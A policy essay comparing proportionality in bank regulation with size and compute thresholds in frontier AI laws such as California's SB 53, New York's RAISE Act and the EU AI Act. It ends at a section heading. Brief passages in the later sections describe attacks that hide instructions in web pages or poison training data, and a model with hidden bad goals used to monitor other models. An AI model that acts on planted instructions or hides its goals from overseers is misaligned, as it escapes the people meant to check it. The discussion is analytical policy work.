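# Should AI safety duties grow with the size of the developer? The banking case for proportionality applied to frontier AI

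## Why financial regulators ask more of large firms

Proportionality is the principle that a firm's regulatory duties should match the risk it poses. Bank regulators often measure that risk by size, so a bank with a trillion dollars of assets follows stricter rules and gets much closer supervision than a village savings bank. Several laws on artificial intelligence now similarly place certain duties only on developers above a size threshold, such as a fixed amount of revenue or spending. Banking offers three main reasons for treating large firms differently: their failure harms more outsiders, compliance costs them less per dollar of business, and supervisors cannot watch every firm closely. Each reason rests on premises that bank regulators seldom have to defend and that may or may not hold for AI.

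Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available for anyone to download, run and change. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training, so a small firm can alter a model it could not have afforded to build.

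### Two kinds of proportionality

Prudential rules are meant to keep financial firms sound. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, applies them to around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and large investment firms. These firms must hold enough capital, which is roughly the owners' own money in the business and takes losses before depositors do. Banks must also hold enough cash or quickly saleable assets to pay depositors who want their money back. Both requirements exist because banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, mostly with other people's money. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) says this leaves them "inherently vulnerable to a loss of confidence".

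"Proportionality" refers here to two different practices, which Restoy (2018) warned against conflating in *Proportionality in banking regulation*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements. Proportionate regulation gives small or simple banks simpler rules to reduce their costs. Proportionate supervision adjusts how closely the authority looks at each firm to make good use of its limited staff. European reporting rules are an example of proportionate regulation. According to Lautenschläger (2017), in *Is small beautiful?*, a statement by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, small banks in the European Union reported about 600 data points to their supervisors, while larger ones reported more than 40,000. If supervisors had instead collected the same 40,000 figures from every bank and read only those of the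 large banks closely, that would have been proportionate supervision, and it would not have reduced the small banks' reporting costs.

### Harm to outsiders

When a bank fails, people with no stake in it also lose money, a cost economists call an externality. The argument from harm rests on three further premises: these costs grow with the bank's total assets, the owners don't pay them and so take more risk than is good for everyone else, and the regulator has a tool that makes failure less likely. If the premises are true, a single standard for all banks leaves the public facing far more expected harm from large banks than from small ones.

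The failure of a larger bank should do more harm, for three reasons. The first is contagion. *Global systemically important banks*, part of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international rulebook for banks, explains that banks owe one another money, so distress at one makes distress at others more likely, and that the fall of a large bank also damages confidence in the rest. It also describes services that are hard to replace, such as processing payments or holding securities for clients. The larger a bank's share of this work, the harder it is for competitors to take it over quickly. The third reason is forced sales. When a bank that needs cash quickly sells its assets, their price drops, and everyone else who holds them is poorer. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a paper on the extra capital that America's most systemically important banks must hold, points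 out that the price falls further when the portfolio is larger. The harm from a failure may therefore grow faster than the size of the bank.

The same paper turns the argument into arithmetic. The expected loss from a bank (EL) equals the loss to the system if it fails (LGD, for "loss given default") times the probability that it fails (PD):

EL = LGD × PD

The aim is to make the expected loss from a giant equal to that from a large but ordinary bank. If the giant's failure would do twice the harm, its probability of failure has to be half. To find out how much capital that takes, the Federal Reserve plotted the returns of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014 and fitted a curve to the worst ones. On that curve the extra capital, in percentage points of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are), comes to

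surcharge = 2.18 × ln(LGD of the giant ÷ LGD of the ordinary bank)

A bank that could do twice the harm thus needs about 1.5 percentage points more capital, and one that could do four times the harm needs about 3. Because only the ratio matters, regulators don't have to estimate the dollar cost of a financial crisis. The figure of 2.18 is less certain than its precision suggests. The historical returns include years when government rescues prevented large losses, and they predate reforms that should make such losses rarer. The Federal Reserve assumed that these two errors roughly cancel out, but conceded that it could not rigorously measure either.

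Even in banking, size is only part of the test. The Basel Committee scores each large bank by giving equal weight to its size, cross-border activity, ties to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard its services are to replace. The score is essentially the bank's average share of the activity of a worldwide sample of large banks, and a share of at least 1.3 per cent puts it on the list of global systemically important banks. The score measures only how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail.

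This reason applies to another industry only if the harm a firm can do to outsiders rises with the law's measure of size, and the extra duties make that harm less likely. In banking, size and harm are closely connected because the loans and debts that make a bank large are the same ones that go bad or go unpaid when it fails. An AI developer's revenue or research budget may also be connected to the damage its models could do, but that connection is not built in and needs separate evidence.

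### The fixed cost of compliance

Every bank needs someone to read a rule, build the reporting system and sign the forms, whether it has fifteen employees or fifty thousand. In the speech *Sometimes small is beautiful, and less is more*, Dombret (2017), a board member of Germany's central bank, said that a large international bank can manage eighty more people in compliance. A bank with fifteen or twenty employees may be unable to afford two, who would add 10 to 13 per cent to its workforce. Dombret meant these figures as an illustration, not as a measurement of compliance costs.

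A regulator needs a reason beyond fixed costs to ask less of small firms. A café with four tables pays more per meal for a clean kitchen than a restaurant chain does, but health inspectors still require one. Restoy argues that simpler rules would suffice for the banks that suffer most from complex ones. International standards are complex because large banking groups run many kinds of risk, each measured in its own way, while a bank that takes deposits and lends to local households runs fewer.

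The argument for proportionality supports simpler rules for small banks, but bank regulators insist that these rules should not be weaker. Lautenschläger would not let small banks hold less capital or liquidity because of their size. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision goes further in *Application of proportionality* (2026), arguing that a simple rule should be stricter to make up for measuring risk crudely. Under an American law of 2018, for example, banks with less than $10 billion in assets may skip the calculation of risk-weighted capital if they keep a high leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets with no adjustment for risk. These banks do less paperwork but must hold more capital in exchange. Regulators have since lowered the required ratio from 9 per cent to 8, in a rule of April 2026 reproduced in Mondo Visione's *US Federal Bank Regulatory Agencies Finalize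 Changes To Enhance Community Bank Leverage* (2026).

The same reasoning would apply to an AI safety duty only if it met two conditions. First, much of the duty's cost would have to be fixed, so that it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Second, a simpler duty would have to protect the public about as well when the developer is small, as a high leverage ratio is supposed to do for a small bank. Without such a substitute, relief for small developers reduces safety, and its defenders would have to return to the argument from harm and show that small developers pose less danger.

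Fixed costs can also limit competition. The OECD's *Balancing prudential regulation and competition considerations in banking* describes capital requirements as a "price tag to entry". If the price is too high for small firms, established banks face fewer challengers and customers may miss out on better rates. Restoy finds this economic case for easing the rules on small banks more solid than the others, but says relief must not weaken a bank's ability to absorb losses or give it a reason to stay small when a merger would make it more efficient.

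Restoy is less persuaded by the political argument, which holds that small banks deserve gentler rules because they lend to households and small businesses that large banks neglect. France, Canada and the Netherlands have concentrated banking systems, and Restoy knew of no compelling evidence that credit is harder to get there than in Germany, which has many small banks. The two speeches disagree about stability. Dombret argued that small institutions had proved more robust in the crisis years, and preferred several thousand varied banks to fifty that are all too big to fail. Restoy replied to arguments of this kind that a small bank often depends on one region or one industry, and that similar small banks have failed together before. Both can be right, since a bank that is sound on its own may still share a weakness with others. Small firms bring benefits in local lending and competition,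 but a regulator has to assess separately how much harm one of them could do.

### The shortage of supervisors

Supervisors have limited time, so they should spend more of it at banks where their attention prevents more harm. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Introduction to the Core Principles* accordingly expects them to devote more time to "larger, more complex or riskier banks".

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises small firms much less closely than large ones. It sorts banks and similar firms into four categories by how much disruption each could cause, from very significant to almost none. Credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives, make up most of the lowest category. Software checks the returns they file and alerts staff to anything unusual, and staff generally examine a credit union individually only after such an alert. The smallest have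 no named supervisor and contact the authority through a central enquiries desk. The authority still assesses them in large groups every year and can inspect any of them at any time.

A regulator short of staff can safely concentrate on large firms only if it can tell from a distance which firms could do serious damage, and if routine returns reveal when a small firm is getting into trouble. A bank's accounts serve both purposes tolerably well. A supervisor of AI developers would need a measure for identifying the developers capable of great harm, and cheap, regular information from the others that would expose a danger in time. Even with good accounts, the British authority worries that looking at small firms one at a time might miss a shared exposure that could make several fail together.

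A shortage of supervisory staff is a reason to watch small firms less closely, but not to exempt them from the rules. A credit union without a named supervisor still has to meet minimum capital and liquidity requirements.

### The minimum for every bank

The full Basel Framework is for internationally active banks, while the Core Principles apply to all banks in all countries. Even the smallest bank must meet minimum capital and liquidity standards and have effective governance and risk management. In debates about AI, the corresponding term is baseline duties, the minimum obligations that apply to every developer. Proportionality applies above these minimums. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines it as keeping rules and supervision consistent with a bank's systemic importance and risk profile, and adds that the purpose is not to dilute the standards.

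National practice varies a good deal. Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil (2026), in *Simple, resilient and proportional*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, compared the special regimes for small banks in six jurisdictions. Asset size is the only criterion that all six use, and the thresholds differ widely. Some also test for complexity, for instance by capping the bank's trading business, or admit only banks that already have a high leverage ratio. The relief on capital and reporting takes several forms:

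| Jurisdiction | What small banks gain | What stays or gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Simpler reporting and public disclosure | Broadly the same capital, leverage and liquidity rules as other banks |
| United States, Switzerland | No risk-based capital ratio | A leverage ratio above the international minimum |
| China | No capital buffers, no capital charge for market risk | A higher minimum of the best-quality capital |
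| United Kingdom (from January 2027) | One capital buffer in place of several, simpler sums for small trading books | Risk-based capital ratios |
| Brazil | Limited simplification of capital rules, lighter public disclosure | Reporting to supervisors, largely unchanged |

Most of these regimes give small banks simpler rules that are at least as strict. The exception is liquidity, where two of the six jurisdictions set no numerical requirement for small banks. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that every bank must observe minimum liquidity standards. Beissinger and colleagues note that governments seeking growth have often driven the recent simplification. They advise tying each exemption to a matching eligibility condition, so that, for example, only banks with small trading books are exempt from the capital charge for trading risk.

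For the largest banks, American law requires standards to tighten as size and risk increase. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) recounts that the Dodd-Frank Act originally set the threshold for these standards at $50 billion of assets, and that Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 but let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with as little as $100 billion in some circumstances. The change did not make a bank with $60 billion any less dangerous. A size threshold is a practical compromise about where to focus effort, and lawmakers can move it without learning anything new about risk.

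### Two meanings of failure

"Failure" has a narrow meaning here. In the Federal Reserve's model, a bank fails when losses reduce its capital so far that it is no longer viable, which is close to what most people mean by insolvency. Supervisors do not try to prevent every failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority, for example, says that it does not run a zero-failure regime and wants failures to be orderly, with another firm taking over the services that customers depend on if necessary. Prudential regulation protects outsiders by keeping banks solvent or by managing their failure.

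An AI developer can cause great harm and stay profitable. If criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer's safeguards have failed, but its accounts may look as healthy as before. Courts might later make it pay, but only after patients have suffered. A developer can also run out of money and hurt nobody except its investors and staff. Bank regulation does consider some harm without insolvency, since the British impact categories also cover the disruption a firm could cause by operating unsafely. But the main tools of prudential regulation are meant to prevent or contain insolvency.

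The Federal Reserve's equation would still make sense for AI if PD stood for the probability that a developer's model does serious harm. However, holding more capital would not lower that probability, and nearly three decades of bank returns do not show what would. Orderly failure is harder to apply to AI. Authorities can transfer a failed bank's deposits to a sound bank, but by the time an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, other people already have copies on their own machines, and those copies keep working whatever happens to the developer.

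## How frontier AI rules use developer size today

California was the first American state to write a size threshold into a frontier AI law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Both figures are in the text of the act, which AGORA's database of AI laws lists as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

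The compute threshold is model-based regulation, meaning it is triggered by features of a model. The revenue threshold is entity-based regulation, triggered by features of the company. A company of any size that trains only models below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53, whereas bank regulation covers even the smallest bank and imposes stricter requirements on larger ones.

The act counts anyone past its compute threshold as a "frontier developer", whether or not they are at or near the highest current level of capability. It would include a firm that trained one model above the threshold and then fell far behind, but not a firm that reached the frontier with less computing.

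Crossing the line takes a good deal of money. Suppose an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then a model at the threshold needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

This estimate uses round assumptions, leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and shrinks as chips improve. But it suggests that a "small" frontier developer in California, with revenue of $500 million or less, may be able to spend $100 million or more on a single training run.

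Revenue is also an odd measure of a young AI company's size. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few customers stays below the $500 million threshold. A small laboratory inside a retail group could exceed it without selling any AI, because the act counts all of its affiliates' revenue.

### What SB 53 requires of small and large developers

Summaries of SB 53 can give the impression that only large developers have to do anything. AGORA's own summary, for instance, lists transparency reports among the duties of large frontier developers, but the statute requires a basic version from every frontier developer. The duties divide as follows:

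| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | No duty | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
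| Models used inside the company | No duty | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
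| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, and notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties | None under the act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

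A frontier developer below the revenue line therefore has to publish which languages its model supports, but not whether it tested the model for any of these dangers. Small banks that get a simpler rule often have to hold more capital in exchange. SB 53, by contrast, drops the safety framework for smaller developers without requiring anything simpler in its place.

Enforcement also depends on developer size. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one with revenue of $400 million that conceals a serious incident breaks the law without risking one of these fines. But a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size, and the court may award legal fees.

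Developers below 10^26 have no duties at all, though the act encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models voluntarily.

### Why California drew the lines there

The legislature explained in the findings at the head of the act that it wanted to alert the public to dangers from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." This reasoning combines the arguments from harm and from cost. In another finding, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed when they do.

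The act tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim the term "large frontier developer" at well-resourced developers. This suggests that the compute threshold is meant to identify potentially dangerous models and the revenue threshold is meant to identify companies that can afford the paperwork. If so, low revenue is a reason to give a developer cheaper duties, but it isn't evidence that the developer's model is safe.

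California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. They also limited the safety framework to large developers, excluded models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed independent audits too, which the committee had still expected in July to begin in 2030, once the young AI auditing industry had had time to grow. Lawmakers did not need to find that a developer with $300 million in revenue had become less dangerous to make these changes, and Congress raised the threshold for large banks in a similar way.

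An earlier version of the act would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make, and California's recommendations of November 2026 came from this kind of review. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Revenue and compute are both fairly simple tests. Outsiders can find a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but they usually have to estimate how much compute went into a model.

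### Four kinds of threshold

SB 53 grew out of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. After vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who published the report in June 2025. The report distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A developer-level threshold depends on a feature of the company, such as how many people it employs. A cost-level threshold depends on the resources that go into a model, usually measured by training compute. A model-level threshold depends on what the model can do, for example how it scores on a test of dangerous knowledge. An impact-level threshold depends on how far the model's effects reach, such as how many people use it.

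The report's example of a threshold from another industry is $250 billion in assets, above which American banks face stricter rules. This is a developer-level measure, but a bank's assets are also a good indication of its impact. In AI, the four measures can give different results. A company with thirty employees could cheaply modify someone else's model, and the modified model could score near the top on a hacking test and be downloaded by a million people. The company would be small by the developer and cost measures and large by the other two.

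The experts considered generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable for AI as the industry then stood. Of the cost-level measures, they preferred training compute, ideally combined with something else. California's legislature followed them on compute but combined it with revenue, a developer-level measure. Revenue, the measure the experts trusted least for AI, now determines most of what a frontier developer has to do.

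### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different test of size. According to the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the bill at that time defined large developers as those that spent at least $100 million on compute. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

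FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the later version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The two laws otherwise have the same scope, except that New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

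The switch from spending to revenue changes which developers count as large. A start-up that had spent $150 million on compute and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the earlier bill but is not one under the later law. Spending on compute is the better measure for a legislator worried about danger, since it at least tracks the effort that goes into models. A legislator worried about compliance costs would do better with revenue, which shows whether the company has money coming in.

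Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful, and the convergence more important. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also placed its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, so a financial regulator will have to decide how much of its usual approach suits AI developers.

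Illinois has followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have now enacted oversight laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists Illinois's SB 315 with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on such frameworks. That consensus covers what a developer should write down and publish, but states that share it could still place the burden on different companies, as New York's change of threshold shows.

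### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. It sets no revenue threshold for frontier models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model does not carry such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on grounds that include the model's capabilities and number of users. The European test thus starts with a cost-level threshold, which officials can correct with model-level and impact-level evidence.

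Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under a lower tier of duties, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act relaxes this for open-source models without systemic risk.

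One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before its articles, says that compliance should take account of the provider's size and that small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, should have simplified ways to comply. European law defines these enterprises as having fewer than 250 employees and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. Many companies that count as small in California are far too large to qualify.

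This is much closer to the way Europe treats small banks. A start-up with forty employees and a model above 10^25 still has to assess its systemic risks, though perhaps in a shorter document. In California, the same start-up would have no duty to assess catastrophic risk, even with a model above 10^26, until its revenue passed $500 million.

### Federal proposals and voluntary commitments

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, though several proposals exist. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. States could not have enforced the size thresholds in those laws during that time.

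Analyses of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, appeared a month later. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thought the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The voluntary commitments the White House obtained in September 2026 use no threshold. They apply to six named companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Naming companies makes it clear who is covered, which is very convenient for a supervisor with few staff. But if a seventh company reaches the frontier, no one has to add it to the list.

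Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a more elaborate test in a framework published in June. The proposed duties would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending alternative would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, which California's law misses. Because only AI revenue counts, the test would also leave out the retail group unless its laboratory met the spending threshold.

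| Regime | Which developers it covers | Test of company size | What size changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 | More than $500 million of gross revenue, with affiliates | Most safety duties and the act's civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, with a link to New York and an exemption for university research | More than $500 million of annual revenue | Whether the developer counts as large |
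| European Union, AI Act | Systemic-risk duties above 10^25 or by designation; basic duties for other general-purpose models | None for coverage | How simply a small or medium-sized firm can comply |
| Anthropic's framework (a proposal) | Those with models above 10^25 that also pass the size test | More than $500 million of AI revenue, or more than $1 billion of AI research spending | Whether the developer has any duties |
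| White House commitments (voluntary) | Six named companies | None | Nothing |

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised revisions within days.

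By contrast, David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued that the bill's 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. In the same post, excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks put the proposed threshold about a hundred times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and would gain an advantage. This is the fixed-cost argument from banking,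 with the added suspicion that the company proposing the rule would benefit from it. The factor of one hundred is less certain than the argument, since developers rarely publish their training compute. If leading models use closer to 10^26 operations, the gap is only tenfold.

On the assumptions used earlier for California's threshold, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in rented chips, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will catch more and smaller companies each year.

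Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the closest thing to an official reply. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Cimino agreed that the draft could be improved, but mostly answered critics who found it too weak, addressing its limits on state law, the government's power to block a model, and how much harm should count as catastrophic. Cimino said the draft had copied California's standard for catastrophic harm.

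The answer to Sacks is in the June framework, which Cimino said the draft translated into legislative language. Under the framework, a start-up with a $14 million model, $20 million of revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties, however far it went past the 10^25 compute line. Sacks's objection therefore largely doesn't apply to a bill that keeps the framework's condition on developer size, but it does apply to one that uses only the compute line. However, any start-up that offers such a model in Europe already faces a presumption of systemic risk at the same figure.

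Anthropic bases its framework's present thresholds on its current understanding of the training a potentially dangerous model requires. The company adds that the computing needed may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense. Sacks and Anthropic are therefore describing the same trend, in which better methods and cheaper chips bring small companies over the computing threshold. Better methods also make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable than it would have been a few years earlier. Sacks is right that the threshold will catch the wrong companies if such models remain harmless, but if they become dangerous, the weak point is the exemption for companies with little revenue.

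Amodei's own argument is hard to reconcile with that exemption. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. A small developer can have poor safeguards as easily as a large one, and is more likely to lack the staff to test them. But few outside the company have taken up the proposals, and in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported a chilly reception.

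## The case for scaling duties with developer size

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is the fullest defence of using developer size to decide who has safety duties. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House's science office after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They want legislators to target the large companies at the frontier, rather than particular models or uses, and to regulate those companies' activities as a whole. They leave open what the duties should be, which could range from publishing safety information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants.

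They reject use-based regulation partly because it burdens many small businesses. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a firm could also do little about a model that had learned during training to deceive people. Without use-based regulation, the choice is between regulating models and regulating their developers.

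### Why compute thresholds date

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training compute used to suit regulators because it roughly predicted a model's abilities, and because training ever larger models took scarce chips and energy, which governments could track. Most of the compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection.

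OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened this connection. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Such a model does better when it has longer to think, but a count of training operations doesn't include that extra computing. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed.

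Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model go on learning after release. Legislators have to decide which of these operations count. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. Other states could decide the remaining cases differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold.

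A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting but create a worse incentive. Developers could stay outside the law by not looking for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under it.

Recent disclosures support the criticism of compute thresholds. By March 2025, Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). Yet *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, still took fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models, Mythos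 and Fable, may still have used more. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the state's duty to publish a report with each new model does not apply to models below the threshold, however capable they are.

These figures also support measuring the company. A laboratory may spend billions of dollars on experiments and staff to learn how to train a leading model with relatively little computing. Its total spending then shows that it is at the frontier, even though the number of operations in its final training run does not. But once the method is known, a competitor may be able to copy it without paying for the research, and neither measure will then identify that competitor.

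### Risks that belong to the firm

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as a much more efficient training method, and build powerful models of its own. An employee the developer failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Or the developer might quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such things. Rules about model testing would not address any of these dangers.

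Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test that the two together would fail. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also do what a single large one can, although none comes near a compute threshold. If a company uses a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, the risk depends on the staff and software around it. And if a developer uses a model with hidden bad goals to train or monitor its other models, a single failure can spread through everything the company makes.

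Regulating the firm also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Under firm-level regulation, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its models.

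Outside scrutiny of this sort has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three aspects of the company's operations: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. The evaluation group METR examined the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore assess a firm as a whole, but the public may learn little of what they saw unless a law specifies what the firm can withhold.

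This is a strong argument for regulating firms but a weaker one for regulating only large firms, because a laboratory with sixty employees can also lose a secret or hire a saboteur. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers and still regulate their security, staff and internal use of AI. They call this a sensible intermediate step and say it would bring many of the same benefits. They therefore need further reasons for a size threshold, which they take from finance.

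### The comparison with banks

American law tends to regulate individual products when they change little, and the firms that make them when they change quickly. A drug stays much the same from year to year, so regulators can approve it once, based on trials. A bank changes its products constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

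Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and claim that widely used AI systems could pose systemic risks similar to those of large financial institutions. They describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies rely on, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the system reads, or plant text in its training data that makes it malfunction later. Either attack could disrupt many businesses at once, even if the model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

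This applies the banking argument from harm to AI by analogy. Large banks and widely used AI systems both provide services that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. The Basel Committee's score measures that dependence, but Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no counterpart to it, and their own trigger is based on research spending. If dependence is the danger, the number of users is a better measure. A company could spend $2 billion a year on research before it had any customers, while another could run someone else's model for a hundred million people and do hardly any research.

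Ball partly accepts this. In an undated interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he suggested that user numbers should trigger consumer-protection laws and research spending should trigger laws about catastrophic risk. This division is reasonable, but under it the comparison with a systemically important bank and the proposed trigger fit different kinds of law.

In the interview, Ball borrows more from how bank supervisors work. American bank examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential notice that a practice breaks no rule but could grow into a problem, and check some months later what the bank has done about it. Ball would like something similar for frontier AI laboratories. This would suit a field where nobody can yet write precise rules, though it takes a lot of examiners' time at each firm.

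### A trigger of $1 billion a year

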